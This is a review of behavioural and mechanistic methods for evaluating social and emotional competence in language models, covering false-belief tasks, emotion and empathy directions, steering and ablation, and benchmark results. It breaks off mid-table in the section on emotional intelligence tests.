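# Behavioural and Mechanistic Evaluation of Social and Emotional Competence in Language Models

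## The abilities in question and the ways to study them

A large language model is a computer program that learns to predict what comes next in a piece of writing by training on an enormous amount of text. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models with further training in holding a conversation, and people ask them for help with grief and personal conflicts as well as homework. Researchers have therefore begun to evaluate the models' social and emotional competence in two ways. A behavioural test scores only what the model writes. In internal analysis, also called mechanistic analysis, researchers read the numbers that the model computes while producing its answer, or change them and observe the effect on the output. The two methods support different claims, which people often confuse.

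Take a user who writes that their dog died this morning after fourteen years together, and that they don't know what to do with his things. The model replies that it is so sorry, that the house must feel wrong without him, and that the bed and the lead can stay where they are for as long as the user likes. (The message is close to a real test prompt. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, used one almost identical to it in a study of Claude at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude.)

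When someone tells a language model that their dog has died, the model's reply raises several separate questions. One is whether the reply is good, which a grieving person or a panel of raters with a scoring guide could judge. Others are whether anything inside the model registers the loss, beyond the word "died", whether that changes the reply, and whether the model understands what has happened to this person. An answer to one of these questions settles very little about the others. For example, a model could produce a stock condolence whenever "my" and "died" appear in the same sentence. Its reply might suit the dog's owner, but it would also console someone whose phone had died, so a good reply alone doesn't show that the model understands the loss.

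### The abilities

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and other mental states to people and use them to predict what those people will do. The usual test is the false-belief task, in which a character's belief differs from reality and the test-taker has to say what the character will do or think. In the version that the psychologists Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner gave to children in 1983, a boy called Maxi and his mother put chocolate in a blue cupboard, and his mother moves it to a green one while he is out playing. The children had to point to where Maxi would look for the chocolate when he came home. According to van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) in *Agentic Large Language Models*, none of the three- to four-year-olds pointed to the blue cupboard, but most of the older children did.

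Theory of mind is less clearly defined than the test makes it seem. Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, attribute much of the disagreement about whether language models have it to two readings of the phrase. On one reading, a model has theory of mind if its answers match people's. On the other, it must also reach those answers by the kind of computation people use. They compare this to multiplication, where a lookup table can give all the right products without containing any procedure for multiplying. They also imagine an engineer who hears of the mirror test, in which a child with a red dot on their forehead shows self-recognition by reaching for their own forehead rather than the reflection. The engineer programs a robot to raise its arm to its forehead whenever its sensors detect a red dot. The robot passes, but this is not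 evidence that it recognizes itself, nor is it a reason to distrust the test when a child takes it.

Emotional intelligence is the ability to perceive, understand, use and manage one's own and other people's emotions. Psychologists measure it with tasks with scored answers. An item might describe a quarrel between colleagues and offer four responses, one of which counts as the most effective.

Empathy is narrower, since it always concerns somebody else's state. Van Duijn and colleagues use a definition by Frédérique de Vignemont and Tania Singer, in which a person empathises when their emotional state matches another's, was caused by observing the other, and is known by them to have that source. Without that knowledge, the response is emotional contagion, as when one mouse's panic spreads to a companion that doesn't know what is wrong. Evaluators of language models can't check most of these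 conditions through a chat window, so they use a simpler distinction. Cognitive empathy means inferring and understanding what another person feels, while affective empathy means responding to those feelings with matching or caring emotion.

In the reply to the dog's owner, the remark about the house feeling wrong is an example of cognitive empathy, and "so sorry" is an example of affective empathy. A reply can easily have one without the other. It can describe exactly what the user is going through but sound cold, or it can be full of sympathy but miss that the user mostly feels guilty about having called the vet too late. Cognitive empathy can mostly be judged from the text, but for affective empathy, a rater who has only the text can score the expression of concern and nothing behind it. For this reason, Jisun (2026), in *Detection ≠ Reliable Control*, limits every claim about empathy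 in language models to what the text expresses.

All these terms name abilities, but a test records behaviour on only one occasion. Cognitive scientists, following the linguist Noam Chomsky, call the ability "competence" and its display on a given test "performance". A child who has the ability can still fail the Maxi task because she did not follow the wording of the question. A base model, which lacks the later training that teaches models to answer questions, may fail to reply in the required format even though a researcher who inspects its probabilities finds "blue" rated higher than "green". It is just as easy to credit a model with an ability it lacks, because the Maxi story and its answer are all over the internet and the model may have memorised them. Anthropomorphism, the habit of seeing human abilities wherever the output looks human, encourages this second mistake. The primatologist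 Frans de Waal coined "anthropodenial" for the opposite bias, the refusal to credit an ability because it does not look like ours.

### Expressing, representing and feeling an emotion

A model expresses sadness when it writes sad sentences. It represents the concept of sadness when some pattern in its internal numbers accompanies sadness across many contexts, such as a user's bereavement, a widow in a novel or a news report of a funeral. Feeling sadness means having an experience. A novelist writing a deathbed scene expresses grief and needs the concept of grief to do so, but may not feel any grief while writing.

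The comparison suits language models rather well, because Sofroniew and colleagues describe the assistant that users talk to as something like a character the model is writing. They use the term "functional emotions" for emotion-like behaviour produced by internal representations of emotion concepts, and they say explicitly that the term does not imply subjective experience. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026), a commentary that compares the idea with what biologists know about emotion, interprets the claim the same way.

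Behavioural tests examine the text a model produces, and internal analysis examines the numbers it computes, so neither measures feeling. Asking the model does not solve this problem, because a program that learned to write from human beings would produce human-sounding reports of its feelings whether or not it had any. Van Duijn and colleagues note that researchers generally regard such self-reports as weak evidence, and that no agreed internal measure of consciousness exists. Even striking results about empathy or emotion in a language model therefore concern expression or representation.

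### What the model computes

A language model first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. The list then passes through a stack of layers, a few dozen of them in the smaller models. Each layer reads the list, computes something from it and from the lists of earlier tokens, and adds the result back in. In symbols, with *h*<sub>ℓ</sub> for the list after layer ℓ and *F*<sub>ℓ</sub> for what that layer computes:

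*h*<sub>ℓ</sub> = *h*<sub>ℓ−1</sub> + *F*<sub>ℓ</sub>(*h*<sub>ℓ−1</sub>)

Researchers call this running list the residual stream. Layers add to it rather than replace it, so what an early layer wrote can still be there many layers later. After the last layer, the model converts the list at the final token into a probability for every possible next token, picks a token, appends it to the text and starts again.

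An activation is the list of numbers at a given layer and token. The three small models in Cadile's *Detecting and Steering LLMs' Empathy in Action* (2025) have activations of 3,072, 3,584 and 4,096 numbers. Single numbers tend to respond to several unrelated things at once, so researchers look instead for directions that correspond to concepts such as grief or politeness. If each activation is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, a direction is a line through that space along which a concept seems to increase. Studies of emotion often call such a direction an "emotion vector".

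All of this requires access to the model's inner workings, which companies rarely give to outsiders. Most studies of model internals therefore use small models that anyone can download, though Anthropic's study of its own Claude is an exception.

### Reading a direction and changing it

The simplest way to find a direction is to compare averages. A researcher collects texts that show empathy and texts that do not, runs the model on all of them, and averages the activations within each group. With *m*<sub>1</sub> for the average over the empathic texts and *m*<sub>0</sub> for the average over the others, the mean-difference direction is

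*d* = (*m*<sub>1</sub> − *m*<sub>0</sub>) / ‖*m*<sub>1</sub> − *m*<sub>0</sub>‖

where the double bars stand for length, so that *d* itself always has length 1. Suppose that activations had two numbers and not thousands, that the empathic texts averaged (2, 1), and that the others averaged (0, 1). The difference is (2, 0), its length is 2, and *d* = (1, 0).

To read a new text, the researcher projects its activation *h* onto the direction by multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results:

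*s* = *h* · *d*

A text at (1.5, 3) projects to 1.5 × 1 + 3 × 0 = 1.5. The empathic average projects to 2 and the other average to 0, so a cut-off halfway between them would class the new text as empathic. The text's second coordinate, 3, is multiplied by 0 and doesn't affect the result. Neither group's average is close to 3 in that coordinate, so the text differs from both groups in some respect that the projection doesn't show. A simple classifier or projection of this kind is called a probe, and a property is decodable if a probe can read it from the activations, whether or not the model uses the information.

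The direction also captures any other average difference between the two groups. If the empathic texts are longer, *d* will partly measure length. Cadile contrasted texts that put human wellbeing first with texts that put finishing a task first, and acknowledges that the resulting direction may track the absence of task focus more than the presence of empathy. The choice of texts often matters more than the method used to find the direction. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2023) found that the mean difference between positive and negative sentiment pointed almost exactly the same way as the direction found by a trained classifier.

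Reading does not change the model, but to steer it, the researcher adds a multiple of the direction to its activations while it writes.

*h*′ = *h* + *αd*

With *α* = 2, the text at (1.5, 3) moves to (1.5, 3) + 2 × (1, 0) = (3.5, 3). If the replies then become more empathic, the direction has some influence on them. But 3.5 is well beyond the empathic average of 2, and real steering experiments can also push a model into states that no ordinary text would produce. Tigges and colleagues say they are wary of the technique for this reason, and at large values of *α* some models stop writing coherently. Values of *α* also can't be compared across studies, because Cadile adds plain multiples of *d*, Jisun measures *α* in standard deviations of the projection, and Sofroniew and colleagues measure it in fractions of the typical length of an activation.

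Ablation takes the direction away. The researcher subtracts from the activation whatever lies along *d*:

*h*′ = *h* − (*h* · *d*)*d*

Ablation changes the text at (1.5, 3) to (1.5, 3) − 1.5 × (1, 0) = (0, 3). *From Directions to Cones* (2025), a study of how models represent factual statements, applies ablation at every layer and every token because a later layer could otherwise add the same information back. Steering tests whether the direction is sufficient to produce a behaviour, and ablation tests whether it is necessary. Both tests need a comparison with a random direction, because almost any damage to a model may change what it writes. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) includes this comparison in its ablation experiment.

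In the toy example, ablation moves the text to the non-empathic average along *d* only because that average happens to be zero. If the two groups had averaged 7 and 5 along the direction, setting the value to zero would have put the text far outside both. In real data, too, both groups can lie on the same side of zero. Every reply that Cadile scored had a negative projection, with the empathic replies less negative. One remedy is mean ablation, which replaces the value with its average over a set of texts and would give (1, 3) in the toy example.

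### Swapping activations between inputs

Unlike steering and ablation, an interchange intervention, which many papers call activation patching, doesn't need a direction to start from. The researcher writes two inputs that differ only in the point of interest, such as "My dog died this morning" and "My dog barked this morning", and runs the model on both. The researcher then runs the "barked" sentence again, but replaces the activation at one chosen layer and token with the activation from the "died" run. If the model now offers condolences, that activation carried the information that the dog had died.

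The usual score is the share of the gap that the swap closes. Suppose the model starts its reply with "sorry" 90% of the time after "died" and 10% of the time after "barked". A swap that raises the 10% to 50% has closed half the gap. Researchers can repeat this across layers and tokens to find where the information is at each stage. They can also swap only the part of the activation that lies along a given direction, which tests the direction with values the model really produces instead of an arbitrary *α*. Results can vary with how researchers construct the altered input and which measure they apply to the output, as Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*.

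### From behaviour to understanding

These tools support several claims about the reply to the dog's owner. From weakest to strongest, these claims are that the model behaves competently, that a relevant state can be decoded from its activations, that this state causally influences the reply, that researchers know the mechanism of that influence, and that the model understands.

A model can behave competently without having a decodable state, because different processes can produce the same answer. *Before the Choice* (2026), a framework for studying how models represent possible futures, calls this "behavioral underdetermination", and the model that consoles phone owners is an example.

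Information that can be decoded from a model's activations does not necessarily affect its behaviour, because later steps may not use it. *Use and usability* (2026), a review of what different disciplines mean by "representation", describes states that carry such unused information as causally inert. Walsh and Barkett (2026) report an example in *Representation Without Control*. They found a direction in a small Google model that separated settled gains and losses from open ones, but steering along it did not reliably change which bets the model chose.

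Showing that a component causally affects behaviour does not establish its mechanism, because the same effect can fit several accounts of what the component does. Hu, Jiang and colleagues give an example from neuroscience. Briefly silencing one region of a zebra finch's brain immediately disrupts the bird's song, but the song recovers after permanent damage to the same region. The initial disruption therefore does not prove that the region produces the song, since the sudden silencing had upset other circuits further along. Experiments on language models have a similar complication, because later components can partly compensate for one that a researcher has removed.

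Finally, even a complete description of a model's computation would not settle whether the model understands, because people disagree about what kind of computation counts as understanding.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) make a related argument in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's "causal ladder" of association, intervention and counterfactual. Evidence from one rung does not justify claims on the next. A probe shows an association. Steering and ablation are interventions, and they usually establish an average effect over many prompts. The claim that a model wrote a particular condolence because of a sadness-related state is a counterfactual about a single reply, and it is harder to establish than most discussion of what a model was "really" doing suggests.

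The order is by strength, and findings need not come in that order. A model can fail a behavioural test even when the information it needed is decodable. Walsh and Barkett saw roughly this when a model's bets did not follow the human pattern, although the distinction behind that pattern could be decoded. Negative results need as much care as positive ones, because when a probe finds nothing or steering changes nothing, the state may be missing or the instrument may be too coarse to detect it. A positive control helps to tell these apart by checking that the instrument detects a difference known to be there before the researcher accepts the null result. Jisun ran such checks on automatic ratings of cognitive empathy and found the ratings too insensitive to small differences for a null result to be informative. Jisun therefore reported the effect of steering on cognitive empathy as unmeasurable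 rather than zero.

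## What output tests show about social reasoning

Researchers often give language models a story about a bag that is full of popcorn but labelled "chocolate". Sam has never seen the bag before and can't see into it. She reads the label, and the question is what she thinks is in the bag. The correct answer is chocolate, which counts as evidence of theory of mind because the reader knows something that Sam doesn't. A reader who only kept track of the bag's contents would say popcorn. If the label were accurate, that reader would also answer correctly, so a correct answer wouldn't show whether the reader had considered what Sam believes.

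Getting from a correct answer to an ability takes an argument:

1. Answering correctly requires representing what Sam believes.
2. The model answers correctly.
3. No shortcut explains its correct answer.
4. Therefore, the model represents what Sam believes.

Researchers have to rule out ways of answering correctly without representing Sam's belief. Psychologists designed these stories for children, and a program trained on much of the internet may easily use shortcuts that no four-year-old would know. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) takes two requirements for a valid test from the psychologists Quesque and Rossetti. The task must separate the other person's mental state from the test-taker's own knowledge, and success must not be explainable by simpler processes such as keyword matching. The popcorn story clearly meets the first requirement, but simpler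 processes are much harder to rule out.

### Whether the task requires representing beliefs

A program could answer the question about Sam correctly with the rule "answer with whatever the label says", and the one about Maxi with "name the place where the chocolate was before the last move". Neither rule refers to what Sam or Maxi thinks. Hu and colleagues describe a subtler case, in which Anne leaves her fork in the kitchen and Sally moves it to the bedroom. A model could predict that Anne will look in the kitchen simply because forks are usually in kitchens.

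A model can also pass a false-belief task by using a sound general ability that applies to photographs as well as people. Suppose someone photographs the chocolate in the blue cupboard, and Maxi's mother then moves it to the green one. Asking where the chocolate is in the photograph has the same structure as the false-belief task, with a photograph in place of a belief. Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026), in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task*, found that a small open model, Qwen2.5-14B, handles both kinds of question with the same internal mechanism, which tracks whether a representation still matches the world. The model may still be taking beliefs into account, since a false belief is a representation that no longer matches the world.

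Researchers often try to make the task more demanding by nesting one belief inside another. "Where does Amy think Ben thinks the cake is?" is a second-order question, and some benchmarks go up to the fourth order or beyond. You, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Belief Nesting*, point out that a nested question may not need nested reasoning. If Amy and Ben watched the cake go into the fridge together, anyone who remembers that one event can answer. You and colleagues therefore count events. For a chain of *k* people, let *s*<sub>1</sub> be the latest event that settles where the first person thinks the cake is, *s*<sub>2</sub> the latest event that settles where the first person thinks the second person thinks it is, and so on down the chain. The effective order of the question is the number of different events in that list:

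*r* = |{*s*<sub>1</sub>, …, *s*<sub>k</sub>}| ≤ *k*

When Amy and Ben watch the cake go into the fridge and nothing else happens, *s*<sub>1</sub> and *s*<sub>2</sub> are the same event and *r* = 1. If Ben then leaves and Amy sees somebody move the cake to the cupboard, *r* = 2, because the move to the cupboard determines where Amy thinks the cake is, while the earlier move to the fridge determines where she thinks Ben thinks it is.

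By this measure, most of the hard questions in existing benchmarks are easier than their labels suggest. Only 36.2% of the highest-level questions in ToMi, 6.6% in ExploreToM and 2.5% in Hi-ToM had an effective order as high as the labelled one. In 85% of Hi-ToM's fourth-order questions, the right answer was also the object's actual location or the answer to a shorter version of the question, so a model could often answer correctly without tracking most of the chain of beliefs.

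### The early claims and rebuttals

The argument over whether language models pass began in earnest with the psychologist Michal Kosinski, who tested 11 models on stories like Sam's and Maxi's. A research assistant who did not know the hypothesis wrote 40 new stories to guard against memorised answers, according to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026). GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, solved 75% of the tasks, about as many as six-year-old children. Kosinski concluded, controversially, that either theory of mind had emerged spontaneously in language models or the classic tests had never measured it in people.

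Tomer Ullman, who later co-wrote the review by Hu and colleagues, replied in 2023 with small changes to the story that reverse the correct answer. In one version, the bag is transparent, so Sam can see the popcorn. GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model that had passed the original story, still predicted that she would believe the label. The "answer with the label" rule would produce the same mistake.

Natalie Shapira and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2024 after testing models on a wide range of tasks. They named their paper after Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's body language. In one of their stories, a hard drive holds audio files but is labelled "video files", and before a new engineer reads the label, her boss tells her to ignore it. Models often failed on altered stories of this kind, which Shapira and colleagues took as a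 sign that the models relied on shallow heuristics. Hu and colleagues consider the story flawed because it introduces the label with the words "Yet, confusingly", which may lead any reader to expect that someone will be confused.

Also in 2024, James Strachan and colleagues compared GPT-4 with people and found that it did at least as well on false beliefs, indirect requests and misdirection. They also found that people, like the models, did worse on stories with Ullman's kind of alteration. The models' drop was significantly larger, so Ullman's objection still holds, but the alterations are less trivial than they look.

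### How more recent models do

All of those results come from models that their makers have since replaced. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, 2026) repeated the exercise with GPT-5, Claude, DeepSeek-R1 and Grok-3-mini, reasoning models that write out a chain of thought before they answer. De Haan and colleagues wrote new stories on the same principles as Ullman's, because his had been public for years and might be in the training data.

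The models were almost perfect on the classic stories and also handled most of the alterations. Reasoning seemed to help, as Claude earned 71% of the available marks on the altered stories with reasoning on and 50% with it off. However, every model scored zero on one of the seven kinds of alteration, and only GPT-5 scored above zero on another.

In one of the failed stories, Adu puts a flower on a chest and leaves for school. Lin moves it to a suitcase and goes out, and then Adu comes home. Claude's reasoning summary called this a classic false-belief task and concluded that Adu would look on the chest. De Haan and colleagues think the models failed because the difference from the classic task is obvious only to someone who pictures the room, presumably because a flower on a suitcase is in plain view. If so, the error is partly a failure to work out what Adu can see from the doorway, and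 some human readers would probably make it too. The sample is also tiny, with two stories for each kind of alteration.

In an experiment in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), researchers used a more sensitive measure. They asked five configurations of OpenAI models, in 1,350 trials, for the probability that a character would look in each container. Adults who know where an object is tend to overestimate the chance that a character who doesn't know will look there, a bias that psychologists call the curse of knowledge. GPT-5 put almost 100% on the container where the character had reason to look and almost nothing on the true location. GPT-4o was erratic, and in one condition it gave the correct container only 43%. GPT-5's near-perfect score is good evidence of accuracy, but the missing bias is a mismatch if the goal is to reproduce human judgements.

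*To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) found that reasoning models generally did no better than their non-reasoning counterparts, and that the small Qwen3-8B did worse on the ToMATO benchmark with reasoning (0.648) than without it (0.705). On Hi-ToM, removing the multiple-choice options greatly improved DeepSeek-R1's performance, so the question format caused some of its errors. Scores fall when a model has to bring about a belief instead of answering a question about one. In the false-belief tasks of *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026), where models had to plan and act, GPT-5 succeeded about 80% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.5 about 48%, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro about a third of the time, and Claude 3.5 Haiku never.

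Newer models have replaced most of these as well. You et al. tested a more recent group on HOPTOM, a benchmark they built so that every belief in the chain depends on a different event. They asked the models to answer without extended reasoning. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for each order of belief.

| Model | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 92.0 | 62.0 | 58.5 | 32.5 | 36.0 |
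| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69.5 | 33.0 | 42.5 | 16.0 | 21.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72.5 | 34.5 | 41.0 | 17.0 | 16.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 60.0 | 49.0 | 32.5 | 14.5 | 14.0 |

The first-order results may be the most surprising, because GPT-5 had already reached nearly 100% on simple first-order stories. HOPTOM's stories contain more events, including deceptions and misperceptions, and its questions have no answer options. Human participants in a small pilot also struggled, answering a third of the questions correctly and only about 9% of those at the fourth and fifth orders. However, they could not reread the stories, so the comparison with models is loose.

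*LUDIUS* (2026), a benchmark of everyday interactions between people and robots, shows the same unevenness. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 did best overall. Averaged over six models, theory of mind ranked 14th of 15 social skills, with a pass rate of 66.1%. Memory and personalization ranked fourth, at 87.4%, so forgetting earlier events is unlikely to be the main reason models failed on theory of mind. The models also differed more on theory of mind than on any other skill, with pass rates from 26.7% to 86.7%.

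Good recent models pass tests based on the classic stories, but they often fail when the story is long, the beliefs are deeply nested or they have to use what they have inferred.

### Why evaluators disagree

Hu and colleagues think that more models and more benchmarks won't settle the disagreement, and they compare the current situation to "Whac-a-Model". They trace the disagreement to the two readings of "theory of mind", matching people's answers and matching their computation. Researchers who report success usually rely on matching answers, while those who report failure usually alter the stories to test whether the computation matches. Both groups would be right if GPT-4 matched people on the standard stories by a method that fails when the bag is transparent.

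Hu and colleagues side with those who care about the computation, partly because nobody could write a test for every behaviour that theory of mind makes possible. They also explain that later success on an altered story may mean less than it seems to, because companies can update a closed model with the very examples critics used to show its failures. Hu and colleagues call this "training away". It is like adding the missing product to a multiplication lookup table after every failure, which makes failures rarer but doesn't make the table able to multiply.

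Training away is a special case of data contamination, the presence of test items in a model's training data. Writing new stories, as de Haan and colleagues did, protects against memorised wording, but a model may still have learned from published examples what kinds of twist to expect. Hu and colleagues recommend testing openly available models because outsiders can keep a fixed copy and know it hasn't changed between tests.

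### Predicting a partner and adapting to one

A person who has worked out that an opponent always plays Rock will start playing Paper. Researchers take this step for granted in people, but Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024) argue in *Position* that it can't be assumed in language models. Most benchmarks measure only what the paper calls literal theory of mind, the ability to predict what others will do, and not functional theory of mind, the ability to adapt to them.

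Their simplest experiment was a game of rock-paper-scissors that lasted 100 rounds, against a partner that made the same move every time. A win was worth 1 point, a tie 0 and a loss −1. They scored adaptation by regret, the gap between what the best possible play would have earned and what the model earned:

regret = Σ<sub>t</sub> (*r*\*<sub>t</sub> − *r*<sub>t</sub>)

Here *r*\*<sub>t</sub> is the reward from the best reply in round *t*, and *r*<sub>t</sub> is the model's actual reward. Against constant Rock, the best reply earns 1 point every round, while choosing at random earns 0 on average. A player that ignored its partner and chose at random would therefore have a regret of about 1 per round.

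Llama 2 70B, an open model from Meta, predicted its partner's moves with 96.8% accuracy and had a regret of 0.971 per round. Mixtral 8x7B had nearly the same accuracy, 96.7%, and a regret of 0.542. Its regret would have been 0.050 if it had played the best reply to its own predictions. A basic program that tallied past moves and rewards had a regret of 0.083. The newer Llama 3 70B had a regret of 0.238 even when Riemer and colleagues told it what its partner was about to do.

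In Rock, Paper, Scissors, the standard game-theoretic strategy is to choose each move at random with equal probability, since no opponent can exploit it. Riemer and colleagues accept that this makes sense among AI systems that all play optimally, but against someone who always plays Rock, it wins only about a third of rounds, while always playing Paper would win them all.

They also found the opposite mismatch in a smaller model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, which had a regret of only 0.074 although it predicted just 63.7% of its partner's moves. Its regret rose to 0.906 against a tit-for-tat partner, whose moves depend on the other player's. Evidently, a model can be good at either prediction or adaptation without being good at the other.

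Newer models are better at adapting. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 play rock-paper-scissors against computer opponents programmed to reason at three levels of sophistication. They replaced the names of the moves with arbitrary letters so that familiar associations wouldn't affect the choices. GPT-5 earned more than the human participants at every level, and did better as the opponents became more sophisticated, while people did slightly worse. In a second game, an employee decides whether to work or shirk while an employer decides whether to inspect. GPT-5 averaged 0.533 points a round as the employee and people averaged 0.545, not a significant difference. These results make Riemer and colleagues' evidence that language models can't adapt out of date, but their reason for measuring prediction and adaptation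 separately still holds.

Sohail and colleagues' results on older models add to that reason. They asked some models to predict the employer's choice before making their own, and every model earned more. Yet the predictions of DeepSeek's chat model were no better than chance, and those of Gemini 2.0 Flash were worse than chance, so the improvement can't have come simply from knowing what the employer would do. Part of the explanation may be that the prompt made the models less likely to keep repeating the same choice. Without the prompt, DeepSeek's model chose to work in only 1.4% of rounds. The groups that switched more often also tended to earn more.

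### Testing for a single model of how minds work

In *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026) test whether GPT-4o has a theory of how beliefs and desires cause actions. Such a theory should apply to any subject matter and work in both directions, from mental states to actions and back. They looked for these properties in GPT-4o's outputs alone and didn't require its theory to be a human one.

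In Muchovej and colleagues' first task, Jason stands next to a closed box, with a covered basket about 50 steps away. Each container holds apples, oranges or both. The prompt states what is in them, what Jason believes is in them and which fruit he likes, and GPT-4o must predict which container he will open. Since walking takes effort, he should choose the box unless he thinks it contains only fruit he dislikes. The real contents should make no difference, because he can't see them. The researchers ran all 243 combinations and recorded the probabilities that GPT-4o gave to "box" and "basket".

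GPT-4o's predictions agreed more closely with a rule-based model that weighed beliefs, desires and effort than with versions that left any of these out. Muchovej and colleagues call such predictions coherent. The test was easy because "box" is the right answer 85% of the time, but a model that always answered "box" fitted GPT-4o's predictions less well than the full model did.

The second task moved the same problem to a film festival, with waiting in place of walking. One film starts in 5 minutes and another in 90, and each is an action film, a romance or both. Every situation with fruit has an exact counterpart with films, so a predictor that used one general theory should give matching answers. The correlation between GPT-4o's predictions in the two settings was only 0.48. Muchovej and colleagues then reversed the question, describing what the character did and asking what he believed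 or wanted. The inferred beliefs matched fairly well across the settings, with a correlation of 0.78, but the inferred desires hardly matched, with a correlation of 0.18.

Finally, they compared GPT-4o's predictions with its inferences in a single setting. Suppose, for example, that Jason believes the box holds only apples and the basket only oranges, and he walks to the basket. A model would contradict itself if it inferred that he likes apples and dislikes oranges but, when asked separately what a person with those beliefs and tastes would do, predicted that he would open the box. Each answer might look reasonable on its own, but they can't both come from the same theory of how Jason acts.

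Muchovej and colleagues scored this consistency in two ways. The stricter one used Bayes' rule, under which the probability of a mental state *m*, given an action *a* and the other known mental states *n*, should follow from the model's own predictions:

*P*(*m* | *a*, *n*) ∝ *P*(*a*, *n* | *m*) · *P*(*m*)

The more lenient score accepted an inferred mental state if GPT-4o correctly predicted Jason's action when given that state. GPT-4o did not reach near-perfect agreement on either score in either setting.

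The contradictions are the most informative part of this evidence, because they don't depend on what people would say. The comparison between fruit and films is less clear-cut, because 50 steps and an 85-minute wait may not be equally off-putting. A sensible person might sit through a romance they dislike to avoid the wait. Muchovej and colleagues don't report how consistent people are across the two settings. However, the difference between the steps and the wait can't easily explain why inferred desires matched so badly.

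The researchers tested only one model, a version of GPT-4o from May 2024, and expect others to behave similarly. GPT-5 was steady on stories that made GPT-4o erratic, which is a reason to test that prediction before treating the result as a fact about language models in general.

### Noticing that someone's beliefs matter

The question "What does Sam think is in the bag?" makes it obvious that Sam's beliefs matter, which is seldom obvious in real situations. Suppose a user asks an assistant to draft a shopping list for a party on Saturday and mentions that they told their sister it was on Friday. The user hasn't asked what the sister believes, but a good assistant would point out that she will turn up a day early.

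Wagner, Alon and colleagues (2024), in *Mind Your Theory*, divide theory of mind into deciding whether and how deeply to think about other minds, and then inferring what those minds contain. They argue that existing benchmarks test only the inference. They gave models the questions from two demanding benchmarks, Hi-ToM and FANToM, and asked what order of belief reasoning each question required. GPT-4o was nearly perfect and the smaller GPT-4o-mini also did well, because the wording of the questions already indicated how deeply to reason.

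A person can get this decision wrong by thinking too little about others' motives and missing a deception, or by thinking too much and seeing hostility in an ordinary offer of help. Wagner and colleagues' experiment shows that the usual tests would not catch these mistakes in models, but it doesn't measure how often models make them. Some more direct evidence of a problem comes from earlier work on the SimpleToM benchmark, which, according to *EnactToM* (2026), found a stark gap between models' ability to state what someone believes and their ability to apply it without being asked.

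### What better behavioural tests can establish

Researchers can learn a lot about how a model reaches its answers without looking inside it. A model that passes a test with a mislabelled transparent bag isn't just following the rule "answer with the label", and a well-chosen series of altered stories can rule out many such rules. Testing whether a principle carries over to new situations is even more informative. Hu and colleagues recommend a benchmark called AGENT, in which a system might learn from scenes where a character saves effort by crossing a bridge instead of walking around a pit. A system that had learned only about bridges would then fail on the test scenes, where a character goes through a hole in a barrier instead of around it.

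Sohail and colleagues inferred strategies from choices by fitting several mathematical models of decision-making to each player's moves in the employee game. The model that best fitted both GPT-5's choices and people's describes a player who anticipates how its own choices will influence the employer. But when they used the fitted model to simulate GPT-5, the simulation switched between working and shirking in 43% of rounds, whereas the real GPT-5 switched in 53%. The method identifies the best-fitting of the candidate strategies, which may not include the true one.

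Failures are no easier to interpret than successes, because a model may fail a test even though it has the competence to pass. De Haan and colleagues give an example from Claude with its reasoning switched off. In the test story, Jake puts toys in a shoe box, closes it and writes "nike shoes" on the label himself. Claude answered that Jake believed the box contained shoes. When the researchers asked why, it changed its answer, noting that Jake had packed the toys and written the label. De Haan and colleagues conclude that reasoning makes models more reliable at finding solutions they could already find, but does not give them a new kind of theory of mind.

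HOPTOM supports the same reply. Human participants scored 9% on its hardest questions, and nobody would conclude from this that people lack theory of mind. You and colleagues also had the models write down who had witnessed each event and who knew about it, then used an ordinary program to look up the answers. Average accuracy rose to 76.6%, compared with 55.2% when the models reasoned step by step on their own. The models could often extract the facts about who knew what, even when they couldn't combine them. But combining those facts is a large part of what the questions were meant to test, and here the program did it.

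Evaluators can also appeal to performance to excuse any failure. To prevent this, Hu and colleagues ask them to name a task's extra demands and test those separately. If a model wrongly predicts that Sam will trust the "chocolate" label on a transparent bag of popcorn, it may not have connected "transparent" with being able to see inside. An evaluator can check by asking, in the same story, what is visible through the plastic, without mentioning Sam's beliefs. If the model answers "popcorn" but still says that Sam expects chocolate, the mistake can't be explained by a failure to understand that the bag is see-through.

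## What output tests show about emotional intelligence and empathy

Suppose the dog's owner writes again and asks whether the dog would have lived if they had called the vet an hour earlier. The model replies that it is so sorry, that guilt like this comes from love, and that an hour would have made no difference. A psychologist could give the model a scored test of emotional intelligence, raters could score the empathy expressed in the reply, or someone could ask the owner whether they felt understood. These measures can disagree, and none of them would show whether calling an hour earlier would have saved the dog.

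### Tests with scored answers

Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025), in *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, gave five published tests to six models, including GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek V3. In one item, an unpleasant supervisor leaves Alfonso's workplace, and the test-taker must choose what Alfonso most likely feels: joy, hope, regret, relief or sadness. In another, a colleague who has just lost his job starts crying ten minutes before the test-taker's next meeting. The options range from cancelling the meeting to telling him that the meeting is extremely important and there may be time to talk later in the week.

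Every model took every test ten times. The table gives the average percentage of the available marks.

| Test | Task | Models | People |
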